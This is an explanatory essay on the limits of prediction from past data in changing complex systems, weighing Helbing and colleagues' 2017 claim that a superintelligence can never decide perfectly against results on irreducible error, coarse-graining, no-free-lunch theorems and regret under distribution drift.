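# Limits of prediction from past data in complex, changing systems, and whether a superintelligence could decide perfectly

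## The claim and what a perfect decision would be

Prediction from past data means finding regularities in records of past events and assuming that they will hold in future cases. Astronomers predict eclipses this way, insurers predict claims, and machine-learning systems (programs that extract regularities from examples) now do it for almost anything that leaves a record. Eclipse forecasts stay accurate for centuries, while forecasts of recessions, wars and share prices often fail within months. Statisticians, physicists and economists have offered many reasons for these failures. Better methods or more data would prevent some of them, but others might remain no matter who or what made the predictions.

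The difference matters for what people expect of a superintelligence. Here, that means a system far better than any human at nearly all cognitive tasks, but still bound by physical law and limited to finite sensors, memory and time. Could such a system decide perfectly?

### The argument of 2017

Helbing, Frey and colleagues (2017) answered no. The nine authors included Dirk Helbing, who studies social systems with computational methods at ETH Zurich, the economist Bruno Frey and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer. They published *Will Democracy Survive Big Data and Artificial Intelligence?* in Scientific American in February 2017, two years after a German original. "In a rapidly changing world a super-intelligence can never make perfect decisions", they wrote, and they gave their reasons in the same sentence. Laid out as premises, the reasons are these:

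1. Systemic complexity, meaning the number of parts in a society and the ways they depend on one another, grows faster than the volume of data.
2. The volume of data grows faster than the ability to process it.
3. Data links carry only so much at a time, so a central decider misses much of what people on the spot know.
4. The world changes rapidly.

Premise 4 is only an opening phrase in the article, but much of the argument depends on it, because a slow decider could eventually catch up if the world did not change. The authors drew two conclusions from the four premises. The first is the sentence about superintelligence. The second is that distributed, local control often works better than central control, especially in systems such as city traffic that are too variable and unpredictable for anyone to optimize in real time.

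The wording changed between the two versions. The key sentence in the German text, *Digitale Demokratie statt Datendiktatur*, mentions data, processing and transfer rates but not complexity. The growth of complexity appears instead in a graph, as a curve with no doubling time, beside lines for data (doubling every 12 months) and computing power (every 18 months).

The 2017 article argues against a political idea, the data-empowered "wise king", a government that knows enough about its citizens to steer them towards the outcomes it wants. Helbing (2014), in *What the digital revolution means for us*, had discussed the same figure as a "benevolent dictator". He asked whether a giant supercomputer, fed with data on nearly all human activity, could plan the world and make better decisions than people do, and concluded that this cannot work. Showing that the optimum is out of reach is enough to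 refute a ruler who promises to optimize the course of the world, but not one who promises only to do better than present governments. The article therefore also needs its comparative claim, that a superintelligence could not match the distributed intelligence of the whole population. Helbing (2015), in *The Self-Organizing Society*, offered a possible link between the two claims, that running a country well over a long time requires close-to-optimal decisions. The dispute then depends on how close to optimal those decisions must be.

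The argument also has a logical gap. Its premises compare rates of growth, which supports the word "never" only if the unprocessed data would have changed the decision. Much of that data might be irrelevant, and Helbing granted in the same 2015 essay that less data can sometimes be better. Helbing's *Responding to complexity in socio-economic systems* (2015) gives other reasons that do not depend on growth rates: spurious patterns in large data sets, systems so sensitive to detail that nobody can predict them well, and optimization problems that take too long to solve even on the biggest supercomputers. In an essay for Edge, *Society Is Not A Machine, Optimization Not The Right Paradigm!*, Helbing wrote that data-driven optimization might work if people knew the right goal and if the world changed slowly, predictably and simply enough.

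The opposing picture is much older. In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, imagined an intelligence that knows every force in nature and the position of everything in it at one instant, and can analyse all those data. For this intellect "nothing would be uncertain", and a single formula would cover the largest bodies and the lightest atom. Laplace's evidence came from astronomy. Before Halley's comet returned, the mathematician Clairaut calculated how Jupiter and Saturn would disturb its path and predicted that it would pass closest to the sun near the beginning of April 1759. Laplace reported that this date was confirmed. He held that a molecule of air follows a course as certain as a planet's, and that only our ignorance makes the two look different.

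Laplace thought the human mind would stay "infinitely removed" from this intellect, and he used the passage to introduce a theory of probability for beings who lack its knowledge. His claim does not flatly contradict that of Helbing and colleagues, who denied that any machine could have the complete facts and unlimited analysis Laplace assumed. Most of the disagreement is about where a superintelligence would fall between a person and Laplace's intellect.

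### Three meanings of "perfect"

One of Laplace's teaching examples, with a bet added, shows why the definition of "perfect" matters. Of three urns, A, B and C, one holds only black balls and the other two only white, and the player does not know which is which. Someone offers the player an even $1 bet that a ball drawn from urn C will be white. The bet wins with probability 2/3, so its expected value is 2/3 × $1 − 1/3 × $1, or about 33 cents. The player accepts, but the ball is black and the player loses $1.

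Declining would have saved the player a dollar, so it was *best in hindsight*, meaning it would have had the best outcome of all the available actions. But accepting was *best on the information*, because it had the highest expected value given everything the player could know when acting.

Now the player also gets a slip of paper with a very large number whose prime factors reveal which urn is black, and has ten seconds to decide. This is enough information to determine the right choice, and a flawless reasoner would factor the number and decline. A person with a pencil cannot factor it in time and does best to accept. Accepting is then *best for the computing power*, meaning that the best procedure the player's hardware and time allow leads to that choice.

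People easily confuse these standards. The National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026), a guide for managers, warns against judging a decision by its result, a habit poker players call "resulting". A player who bets at even odds with a 51 per cent chance of winning still loses almost half the time. Over 10,000 such one-dollar bets, though, the expected gain is $200 and the chance of finishing ahead is about 98 per cent.

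No decider can count on being right in hindsight once anything relevant is uncertain. Suppose the decider cannot rule out either of two states of the world, and a different action is better in each. Either action then has some chance of being wrong. Over a thousand independent choices, a decider with a 1% chance of being wrong in hindsight on each has a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, about 1 in 23,000, of getting them all right. *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on AI, gives the example of a man who sees no traffic, crosses a Paris street to greet a friend and is killed by a cargo door that has fallen off an airliner. Crossing was rational, and Russell and Norvig write that always choosing the action that proves best after the fact would require crystal balls or time machines.

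In this sense, the 2017 conclusion is true but trivial. It doesn't depend on any of the four premises, and it would hold even in a world that contained only three urns.

Making the best decision the available information allows is a fairer standard, and here the premises begin to matter, especially the one about processing. Russell and Subramanian observe in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* that choosing an action takes computation and computation takes time, so no agent in a non-trivial environment can always act at once on everything its knowledge implies. A chess program might be certain to find the right move eventually and still take 10⁵⁰ times too long. A superintelligence runs on physical hardware, so it also falls short of this standard, though perhaps by very little on many problems.

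Russell and Subramanian proposed a standard that a real machine could meet. They call an agent bounded-optimal if its program does as well as any program could on the same hardware in the same environment. They showed how to construct such agents for a simple class of machines, using a model of automated mail sorting as an illustration. The survey *(Ir)rationality in AI* (2023) notes that bounded optimality may be unattainable in some cases, but premises 1 to 4 don't rule it out, because it already takes the machine's limits as given.

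So the harder questions are how large the shortfall is, and whether a superintelligence would still far outdo people. Regret measures the shortfall as the difference between what a decider got and what the best alternative would have given. In the urn example without the slip of paper, a player who accepts the bet has a regret of one dollar whenever the ball is black, which averages 33 cents. A player who refuses has a regret of one dollar whenever it is white, which averages 67 cents. Neither player decides perfectly, but refusing leads to twice as much regret on average.

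The urn example also shows where intelligence helps. A faster machine does better than a slower one when the slip is on the table. Without the slip, more thought can't improve on accepting, and only a look inside an urn would help. Russell and Norvig treat gathering information as part of rational action, so a clever decider also seeks out evidence.

### How a model learns, and where its errors come from

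In most real decisions, the decider doesn't know the odds and has to estimate them from past cases. For example, a bakery may want to predict how many loaves it will sell tomorrow. Its records give the weekday and temperature (the inputs, x) and the number of loaves sold (the outcome) for each past day. A programmer picks a family of formulas, such as a straight line relating sales to temperature for each weekday. A computer then learns by searching the family for the formula whose predictions are closest to the recorded sales. The baker enters tomorrow's weekday and temperature into the chosen formula, f, to get a forecast.

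What matters to the baker is the error on days that are not in the records. Statisticians would like to average the error over every case the underlying process could produce, but, as *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) points out, that process is almost always unknown, and the past sample has to stand in for it. If the error is the squared distance between forecast and outcome, its expected value for given inputs splits exactly in two:

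expected squared error = v(x) + (m(x) − f(x))²

Here m(x) is the true average of sales on days with those inputs, and v(x) is the variance of sales around that average. Say the bakery averages 200 loaves on warm Saturdays, with a standard deviation of 20, and the formula predicts 210. The expected squared error is 20² + 10² = 500. A better formula could reduce this to 400, the variance of sales, but no lower.

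That 400 is the irreducible error, the error that remains for a given set of measurements however good the model is. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) proves the identity and adds that no predictor, human or machine, can have a lower error. A superintelligence that knew only the weekday and the temperature could not predict better than a statistician who had already found the right average.

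But the floor depends on the measurements as well as the bakery. In *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, Yan and Rahal (2024) argue that any claim of irreducibility is conditional on the information used. If the formula included a calendar of street festivals, some of the scatter would become predictable. Likewise, in Laplace's urn example, the probability that urn C is black rises from 1/3 to 1/2 when the player learns that A is white, and to 1 when the player learns that B is white too, although the urns' contents have not changed. *Let Time Tell* (2026) therefore uses separate terms for unmeasured causes and pure noise.

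The other 100 comes from the formula. Part of it may come from a wrong model, because if sales level off in hot weather, no straight line will fit, however long the records. Part may come from having too little data, since one rainy day among a dozen Saturdays can tilt the fitted line away from the best one. *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023) groups the two as learning error, which depends on how someone goes about the task, whereas irreducible error depends on the task alone. Reducing one part can increase the other. A more flexible family of formulas is more likely to contain a good one, but finding it takes more data. With too little data, the computer fits chance details of the past days and predicts new days badly, which statisticians call overfitting.

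All of this assumes that tomorrow's sales come from the same process as yesterday's, an assumption Yan and Rahal state in their breakdown of error. It may not hold. If a supermarket opens across the road and the Saturday average drops to 150, a formula that still predicts 210 misses the average by 60, and the expected squared error rises from 500 to 20² + 60² = 4,000. More records from before the opening would not help. Such change over time in the process that generates the data is called non-stationarity.

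The premises of 2017 affect different parts of this sum. If complexity outgrows data, there are fewer records for each kind of situation. If data outgrow processing, the machine has to skip records or use cruder formulas. Limited transfer leaves the centre with fewer measurements than the people on the spot have, and so with a higher floor, while rapid change produces errors like the one in the supermarket example. But the premises don't quantify these errors, and a superintelligence might shrink all of them without bringing any to zero. Even a very intelligent machine could not have lowered the forecast before the first customer left if it saw only the bakery's own till data, but it could have done so if it had read the supermarket's planning application.

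## Whether complexity outgrows data and computing power

Premises 1 and 2 make claims about growth that can be compared with figures. In *SMART DATA* (2015), Helbing used the same doubling times as the German article, 12 months for data and 18 months for processing power. He pointed out that people therefore produce as much data in one year as in all earlier years together. At those rates, data grow about 1,000-fold in ten years and processing power only about 100-fold. If computers could process all the data at the start, they could process only about a tenth of the data ten years later. Helbing called the result a "flashlight effect": people can look at anything but have to know where to point the light.

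Helbing gave no growth rate for systemic complexity, but he argued that it grows even faster than data as the world becomes more networked, because every new product or invention can combine with all the earlier ones. He told Gürtler (2018), in the interview *Decomplexing the system*, that connecting everything with everything else creates a "combinatorically exploding number of possibilities".

### Counting links, states and orderings

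A system's complexity grows faster than its number of parts, but how much faster depends on what one counts. A system of n parts has n(n−1)/2 possible links between pairs. If each part can be on or off, the system has 2ⁿ joint states. If the order in which the parts act matters, there are n! possible orders, where n! means n × (n−1) × … × 1.

| Parts | Possible links | Joint on/off states | Orderings |
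|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 1,024 | 3,628,800 |
| 300 | 44,850 | about 2 × 10⁹⁰ | about 3 × 10⁶¹⁴ |
| 600 | 179,700 | about 4 × 10¹⁸⁰ | about 10¹⁴⁰⁸ |

The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so no physical machine, including a superintelligence, could keep a separate record for every state of 300 switches.

Whether complexity outgrows data also depends on whether we count links or states. Doubling the number of parts roughly quadruples the number of possible links, so links outgrow data that double every year only if the parts double in less than two years. The number of joint states grows much faster, because it doubles with each extra part that can be on or off. If a town adds two street lamps every year, the number of joint states of its lamps quadruples every year, which is faster than Helbing's rate for data.

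Premise 1 is true by this count and always will be, but the count is a poor guide to how hard a system is to predict. If one light sensor controls 300 street lamps, the lamps have 2 × 10⁹⁰ conceivable states, but only two ever occur, all on and all off. The formula for links also gives too high a figure, because it counts every possible link. If each person in a country deals with 100 others, the number of actual links is 50 times the population, so it grows only as fast as the population.

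Measuring systemic complexity over time requires a definition, but Xu, Bi and colleagues (2025) note in *Predictability of Complex Systems* that even "complex system" has no standard one. Some narrower measures exist, though none supplies the missing growth rate for Helbing's third curve. Economists publish an index of economic complexity, which scores countries by how varied their exports are and how few other countries can make them. Because these scores are relative, they can't show how fast the whole world is becoming more complex. Other researchers estimate a system's predictability, the highest accuracy that any forecast of it could reach. Xu and colleagues mention work on how natural disasters alter the predictability of people's movements, and on how environmental change affects how far ahead the climate can be predicted. Estimates of an economy's predictability over many years would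 test Helbing's worry more directly than a count of links, because a decider needs good forecasts, however many links there are.

### Data and computing power since 2015

The curves for data and computing power are easier to check. The market-research firm IDC estimated that the world created or copied 33 zettabytes of data in 2018 (a zettabyte is 10²¹ bytes). *Flying Blind in a 17 PB/s Data Storm* (Larini, 2026), by IDC's chief executive, gives a rate of 6.9 million gigabytes per second for 2025, or about 218 zettabytes over the year. The annual volume therefore doubled about every two and a half years. Had it doubled every 12 months, it would have exceeded 4,200 zettabytes in 2025. IDC's forecast for 2029 implies even slower growth of about 25% a year, or a doubling every three years. Helbing had predicted in 2015 that, within ten years, sensors in everyday objects would make data volumes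 double every 12 hours.

These numbers are rough. Digitalisation World's *Data storage crisis ahead?* reported that IDC revised parts of its method over time, so the early and late figures are not strictly comparable. IDC also counts copies, and Larini put original content at only a tenth of the total.

Computing power, by contrast, has grown quickly. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Growth was faster in 2023, at roughly sixfold, and there are faint signs that it is slowing further. The useful work the chips can do may be growing faster than their raw power. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for November 2026 put the growth in capacity for running AI agents (programs that carry out tasks over many steps) at 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold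 for computing capacity.

Better algorithms also let a machine do more with the same chips. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to measure by how much. They used 1,324 test scores from 179 AI models to place all the models on a single scale of capability, C. They then assumed that

C = k log F + b

where F is the number of operations used to train the model, k is the benefit of extra computation and b is the quality of the algorithms. They estimated k from three families of models, comparing larger and smaller models built to the same recipe, and got an average of 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The computation needed to reach a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, every year. The weak point is k, which differed so much between the three families that the estimates range from no improvement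 at all to a factor of 50. A separate measure makes the bottom of that range look unlikely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given level of performance on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming had fallen five- to tenfold a year, although cheaper hardware and competition account for part of that.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
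| Processing power, as Helbing gave it in 2015 | 1.6-fold | 18 months |
| Data, as Helbing gave it in 2015 | 2-fold | 12 months |
| Data created or copied, 2025–2029 (Larini) | 1.25-fold | about 3 years |
| AI computing power sold, since 2024 (Epoch AI) | 2.5-fold | 9 months |
| Efficiency of AI training (Ho and colleagues) | about 6-fold (range 1 to 50) | about 5 months |

On these figures, data no longer grow faster than the computing power available to process them. New AI computing power per byte of new data is doubling every year, before any gain from better algorithms. However, Epoch AI's estimate leaves out ordinary processors, whose total capacity may have grown more slowly. AI models also perform many operations on each word they read, so some of the new capacity goes into studying the same data more thoroughly instead of covering more data. Storage also limits how much data can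 be processed. IDC's *Worldwide Global StorageSphere Forecast, 2025-2029* describes data generation as accelerating while storage expands with "uncertainty and restraint". A large share of the world's data surely still goes unread.

Even so, a gap that reversed within about ten years doesn't justify the word "never". The present gap could also reverse, because computing power can't keep growing 2.5-fold a year forever.

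The data that goes unread may not matter much either. Helbing's own example is the particle accelerator at CERN, which keeps only 0.1% of its measurements, the ones physicists need to test a particular prediction. He concluded that theory has to guide the choice of data, and a superintelligence could presumably choose its data that way too.

### Predicting without tracking every state

The main reply to premise 1 is that a predictor rarely needs to know the state of every part. Suppose the bakery has 300 regular customers, each of whom buys one loaf on a warm Saturday with probability 2/3. There are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible patterns of who buys and who doesn't, but the baker only needs to know how many loaves to bake, and that number has 301 possible values. If the customers decide independently, sales average 200 with a standard deviation of about 8.

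Physicists call this coarse-graining, which means describing a system by fewer, larger-scale variables. In the standard example, an office contains about 10²⁵ air molecules, and *Prediction* (2010) notes that the path of each one becomes unpredictable after a few collisions. The room's temperature and pressure still follow simple laws.

Helbing's concern with interdependence still applies here, because totals are steady only when the parts vary more or less separately. The earlier version of the bakery had the same average of 200 loaves but a standard deviation of 20. A correlation of 0.017 between every two customers' choices is enough to raise the standard deviation from 8 to 20, and it is far too small to notice in a single pair. A street festival or a rumour about the flour could easily produce it. More links between people can therefore make even the coarse forecast worse, unless the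 forecaster can measure the influence the customers share.

Sparse interaction also reduces the work. If each of 300 on/off parts depends directly on only five others, a table with 2⁵ = 32 rows gives the next state of any one part, and 9,600 rows describe the behaviour of the whole system. Modularity, in which a system's units have many links inside them and few between them, reduces the work further. If the 300 parts fall into 30 separate groups of ten, each group has 1,024 states, and a decider who studies the groups one at a time has 30,720 states to consider instead of 2 × 10⁹⁰.

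Helbing himself recommends modular design to keep complexity manageable and stop failures from spreading. He would combine it with local control, but a central decider would also find a modular society easier to predict. However, the units have to stay separate when it matters. Helbing told Gürtler that the collapse of the financial system had shown how too many links create systemic risk, and he suggested a tax on links. If a tax could slow the growth of complexity, that growth depends partly on policy, and a superintelligence might help design systems that are easier to predict.

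### Cellular automata and computational irreducibility

A system can be easy to describe but hard to predict. The physicist Stephen Wolfram showed this with cellular automata. In the simplest kind, a row of black and white cells changes in steps, and each cell's next colour depends only on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, and a rule assigns a next colour to each pattern, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules, which Wolfram numbered from 0 to 255. Under some rules the row soon settles into a single colour, while under others it keeps producing patterns that look random.

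Wolfram proposed, based on computer experiments, that most of the complicated rules are computationally irreducible. Finding the state after a million steps requires computing all million steps or doing an equal amount of other work. He thought such systems are common in nature and explain why scientists have so much trouble with complex systems. If he is right, no intelligence could find a shortcut. A fast enough machine could still predict the system by computing each step before the system takes it. But it would need the exact state of every cell at the start, and to predict a society this way it would have to simulate everyone in it.

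Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, replied that forecasters seldom want the state of every cell. The two physicists grouped the cells into blocks of N, replaced each block with one large cell, and searched for a rule that would predict the large cells without error. If f is the original rule, C the replacement of blocks by large cells, and g the new rule, then every starting row a has to satisfy

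C(fᴺ(a)) = g(C(a))

Running the original rule for N steps and then coarse-graining must give the same row as coarse-graining first and then running the new rule for one step.

Israeli and Goldenfeld's best example is rule 146, which produces seemingly random patterns. Under this rule, a cell becomes black if it and both its neighbours are black, or if it is white and exactly one neighbour is black. They grouped the cells into blocks of three and treated each block as one large cell, which was black only if all three of its cells were black. Three black cells in a row can arise only from five in a row one step earlier, which require seven the step before that, and those require nine. A large cell is therefore black after three steps only if it and both of its large neighbours were black to begin with. The large cells thus follow rule 128, one of the simplest rules, under which every black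 region shrinks steadily from its edges. A forecaster can calculate with one division when a wide black region will disappear, without running the automaton.

This forecast omits everything less than three cells wide, and the fine pattern is as hard to predict as before. This matters only if the forecaster needs the fine pattern.

Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse versions of 240 of the 256 rules. They found none for the other 16, which include rule 30 and its mirror images, and couldn't tell whether the cause was limited computing power or something more fundamental.

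Rule 110 is the crucial case because it can carry out any computation that any computer can, and it was the only one of the 256 rules that Israeli and Goldenfeld knew to be provably irreducible. They found a very simple coarse version of it, but they called its behaviour trivial. In rule 110, the sequence white-black-white-black-white can occur only in the starting row. If a large cell is black when its five cells show that sequence and white otherwise, every large cell is white from the first step onward. Israeli and Goldenfeld also found richer descriptions of rule 110, but the savings were modest. With blocks of 11 cells, they could do without 463 of the 2,048 possible block values.

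Later accounts make the result sound stronger. For example, *Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems* (2008) reports that rule 110 became a much simpler, predictable system after coarse-graining. The coarse rule is much simpler and predictable, but it predicts almost nothing of interest about rule 110.

In a longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld argued that the chance of finding some coarse description approaches certainty as the blocks get larger. The example of rule 110 shows why finding "some" description may not be enough. But their work shows that an irreducible system can still be predictable in some respects. In one of their examples, each cell of an automaton holds a letter that follows rule 110 and a digit that follows rule 128,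 and the digits are easy to predict even though the automaton as a whole is irreducible.

It is uncertain how far this applies to societies. The 2008 paper suggests that successful prediction in economics may depend on finding the right level of description. Israeli and Goldenfeld were more careful and limited their conclusion to systems whose complexity comes from very simple rules. In a cellular automaton, every cell follows the same fixed rule and responds only to its neighbours, whereas people differ, change their habits and react to news from the other side of the world. A coarse forecast also helps only with decisions that don't depend on finer detail. A good estimate of next year's unemployment rate is useful to a finance minister, but a worker deciding whether to look for another job needs a more detailed forecast.

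### What the no-free-lunch theorems prove

The no-free-lunch theorems are a more general argument against any master predictor. David Wolpert published a version for learning in 1996, and he and William Macready published one for search and optimization in 1997. Under the learning theorem, all learning methods make the same number of errors on cases missing from the data, when errors are averaged over every possible relation between inputs and outcomes with equal weight on each.

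Wolfram's 256 rules illustrate the proof. Suppose a learner watches an automaton with an unknown rule and has seen what follows seven of the eight patterns. Two rules fit these observations, one that produces a black cell after the eighth pattern and one that produces a white cell. If all 256 rules were equally likely at the start, these two are equally likely now, so any prediction about the eighth pattern, even a superintelligence's, has a one-half chance of being right. If the learner has seen only five patterns, eight rules remain, and they split four to four on each missing pattern, so the chance is still one half.

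The result depends on giving every rule equal weight. A learner that knows something about the rule's structure can sometimes fill in a pattern missing from the data. For example, if it knows that the automaton treats left and right alike, as 64 of the 256 rules do, and the missing pattern is black-black-white, it can copy the answer from white-black-black and be certain of it.

The actual world is highly structured. If every conceivable relation between past and future were equally likely, records of past eclipses would be useless for predicting the next one, and Clairaut could not have calculated the return of Halley's comet. The claim in *Prediction* that "most" dynamical systems are unpredictable refers to systems picked at random from all possible ones, so it may not hold for the world's traffic, trade and weather, which are not a random sample. The theorems also apply equally to people,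 committees and markets, so they do not support the claim that distributed intelligence would outdo a central machine.

They do show that every learner, however intelligent, needs assumptions that go beyond its data. A wrong assumption then hurts the learner as much as a right one helps. If the automaton does not treat left and right alike, the learner who copies the mirror-image answer may get the eighth pattern wrong, and the seven observed patterns may not reveal the mistake.

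## Learning from the past while the world changes

The process behind the data often changes, even when a forecast assumes it stays the same. When it does, older records describe conditions that no longer hold, and adding more of them can make the forecast worse. This affects a company that trains a language model on old web pages as much as a baker who forecasts from ten years of sales figures.

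The harm depends on what has changed. *Drift Happens* (2026), a study of how neural networks cope with change over time, distinguishes three cases. Covariate shift is a change in the inputs alone, as when the bakery's town gets more hot days but the bakery sells as many loaves on a hot day as before. Label shift is a change in how common each outcome is, as when the bakery starts to sell out more often. Concept drift means that the same inputs now lead to different outcomes, as when the supermarket opened and the bakery's Saturday average fell to 150 loaves. Old records of hot days stay useful under covariate shift but lead to wrong predictions under concept drift, and the baker can't tell from those records alone that this has happened.

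### How much of the past to use

A handful of recent records gives a poor estimate, so discarding all the old ones doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the bakery sells k kinds of bread, and the baker wants to know what share of customers currently want each kind. Each sale is one sample, and the baker estimates the shares from only the latest r sales.

We can measure the error by the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the estimated and true shares of each kind. It is the fraction of demand that the estimate assigns to the wrong kinds. The same distance measures drift, or gradual change in the process. D denotes the most that tastes can move between one sale and the next.

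The estimate then has two sources of error. Chance in a sample of r sales causes an error of about √(k/r), which shrinks as r grows. Stale data cause an error of up to about rD, which grows with r, because the oldest sale in the window is r steps out of date. With 100 kinds of bread and D = 0.0001, the two errors are:

| Latest sales used (r) | Sampling error, √(k/r) | Error from stale data, rD |
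|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 2,154 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 5,000 | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

The total is close to its lowest when the two errors are equal. Setting √(k/r) = rD and solving for r gives

best window: r ≈ (k/D²)^(1/3)

error: about (kD)^(1/3)

In the example, the best window is about 2,150 sales and the error is about 0.2, so the baker misjudges roughly a fifth of demand. If tastes never changed, the baker could use a million sales and reduce the error to about 0.01.

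The computer scientists Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *Nonparametric Density Estimation under Distribution Drift*, proved that no method can beat this error by more than a constant factor if only the limit D is known about the change. Their proof constructs a hard case. In the baker's terms, demand was spread evenly over the 100 kinds until about 2,150 sales ago. Since then, within each of 50 pairs of kinds, customers have either kept their habits or moved slowly from one kind to the other. Sales from before the change look the same whichever pairs changed, so they don't help identify those pairs, however many the baker has kept. The sales since then are too few to identify them reliably. Mazzetto and Upfal also showed that tastes can drift in a way that keeps the average error at this level indefinitely.

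The theorem establishes how the floor scales with k and D, but not its exact value. With the constants from the proof, the lowest error that any method can guarantee in the bread example is between about 0.002 and 0.2. The cube root predates this theorem. Bartlett studied learning with limited drift per step in 1992, and Barve and Long proved a matching floor in 1996 for programs that sort cases into two classes.

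### When data must outgrow complexity

This bound makes it possible to test the claim of Helbing and colleagues that complexity outgrows data. Suppose the world changes by a total of V each year, and N samples arrive each year at even intervals. Each step then brings a drift of D = V/N, and the floor is of order

(kV/N)^(1/3)

It falls only if N grows faster than kV. This condition follows from the theorem, though Mazzetto and Upfal don't discuss yearly growth.

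If the bakery makes 10,000 sales a year and V is 1, D is again 0.0001 and the best window covers about 11 weeks. Eight times as many sales would halve the error, to about 0.1. The best window would then hold four times as many sales but cover half as much time, so a busier bakery should discard old sales data sooner.

If N doubles every year, as Helbing assumed for data, and k and V stay fixed, the floor halves every three years. But if k counts the joint states of a set of on/off variables, adding one interacting variable a year doubles k each year, which cancels the doubling of data. Data has grown more slowly in recent years, by about 25% a year, and at that rate one new variable every three years would cancel the growth. If change also speeds up, V rises, and so does the floor.

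The formula doesn't include computing power, so a superintelligence that had only the till records and the limit D would face the same floor as the baker. Faster chips can't overturn this version of the growth argument, and in that respect it is stronger than the original.

Its weak point is k, the number of categories. In *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (Mazzetto, 2024), the sampling error depends on how widely the probability is spread across the categories, and k only sets an upper limit. When no category is extremely rare, (√p₁ + √p₂ + …)² replaces k, where p₁, p₂, … are the probabilities of the categories. This equals k if all categories are equally likely and is smaller otherwise. If five kinds of bread share 90% of sales equally and 95 other kinds share the rest equally, it is about 27 instead of 100.

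A new on/off variable doubles this effective number only if it is on about half the time in every situation. If it is on 1% of the time, the number grows by a factor of only about 1.2. Coarse-graining can reduce k further. So the growth argument needs evidence that kV is growing faster than N for the outcomes a decider cares about.

### What the bound assumes

The floor is a worst case over all patterns of change within the limit. It assumes that the samples are independent, that there are no sudden jumps, and that the learner knows of no pattern in the change it could exploit.

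The last assumption matters most, as an example from Mazzetto and Upfal shows. Suppose a share 1 − D of demand is spread over the k kinds in a way that never changes, while the remaining D moves to different kinds at every step. A learner who knows only that tastes move by at most D per step can guarantee an error of about (kD)^(1/3), or 0.2 in the bread example. But the changes here don't add up, so today's tastes also differ from those at any past time by at most D. A learner who knows this can use all the old records and reduce the error to the order of D, or 0.0001. That is about a 2,000-fold improvement, though with 100 kinds of bread it would take about ten billion sales.

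More familiar patterns, such as trends and seasons, help in the same way, by letting a learner correct old records instead of throwing them away. If the share of customers who want rye bread rises by one percentage point every year, the baker can still use sales records from five years ago by adding five points to the share they show. A superintelligence would probably find many patterns that people miss, and the floor would then apply only to the remaining unexplained change. It could also lower the floor by observing more often, for example by asking customers who leave empty-handed what they wanted.

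### Choosing the window without knowing the drift

In practice, the baker doesn't know D and can't measure it directly, because each moment supplies only one sale. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (Mazzetto and Upfal, 2023) presents an algorithm that works without knowing D. It starts with the latest sale and keeps doubling the window. At each stage, it compares the estimate from the latest r sales with the estimate from the latest 2r. If chance could explain the difference, it accepts the longer window and continues. If the difference is too large for that, tastes have probably changed, so it stops and uses r sales.

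With high probability, the algorithm's error is at most a constant factor times the error from the best window, plus a very small term. If tastes haven't changed, the algorithm usually uses more than half of the records. Not knowing the amount of drift therefore adds little error compared with the drift itself.

This algorithm can estimate shares only if the number of categories is fixed and known in advance. Mazzetto removed that requirement in the 2024 paper, so the newer method also works for an online shop that keeps adding and dropping products. But both algorithms detect a change only after enough new samples have arrived to reveal it, and a decider may have to act before then.

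### Regret when the best choice keeps changing

Another problem is that a decider often sees the results of only the actions it takes. *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards* (Besbes, Gur and Zeevi, 2014) studies a gambler who faces K slot machines whose average payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and change over time. In each round, the gambler plays one machine and sees only what that machine pays.

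Regret here is the gap between the gambler's expected winnings and those of an oracle that always plays the machine with the highest current average. Let V now be the total change over T rounds, counting the largest change in any machine's average at each step. For every strategy, some pattern of change within this limit causes a regret of at least the order of

(KV)^(1/3) × T^(2/3)

Besbes and colleagues also gave a strategy that comes close to this minimum. Dividing the minimum by T gives a regret per round of (KV/T)^(1/3), which has the same form as the drift bound, with V/T as the drift. With ten machines and a change of 0.0001 per round, the regret is about 0.1 per round, ignoring constants. If the payoffs never changed, total regret over a million rounds would be on the order of √T, or 1,000, which is 0.001 per round.

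The difference arises because the gambler has to keep checking machines that used to pay badly. Besbes and colleagues describe a tension between "remembering" and "forgetting", in addition to the usual tension between trying new machines and playing the best one found so far. Using more old payoffs makes an estimate steadier but more likely to be out of date.

Continuous choices, such as setting a price, follow a similar rule. In *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization*, Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2013) calculated the "price of non-stationarity" for such choices. In the most favourable case they list, the cost curve has a single well-defined lowest point and the decision-maker gets noisy readings of its slope. Regret then grows as log T in a stable world and as √(VT) in a changing one. Over a million decisions with V = 1, regret is about 14 in the stable world and 1,000 in the changing one, again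 leaving out constants.

Besbes and colleagues also found that a good strategy can bring the average regret per decision as close to zero as one likes if total change grows more slowly than time, but that no strategy can guarantee this if total change grows in proportion to time. In a world that keeps changing at a steady pace, a decider may therefore never catch up with the oracle, however long it learns. This is the best mathematical support for the word "never" in the 2017 article.

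This support is limited, though. The oracle knows the current odds, which nobody could work out from past payoffs, so a gambler with positive regret may still be making the best choice given the available information. The shortfall also shrinks when the decider can make more observations for each unit of change. Because the bound is a worst case, it doesn't show how much regret the changes in any actual economy would cause.

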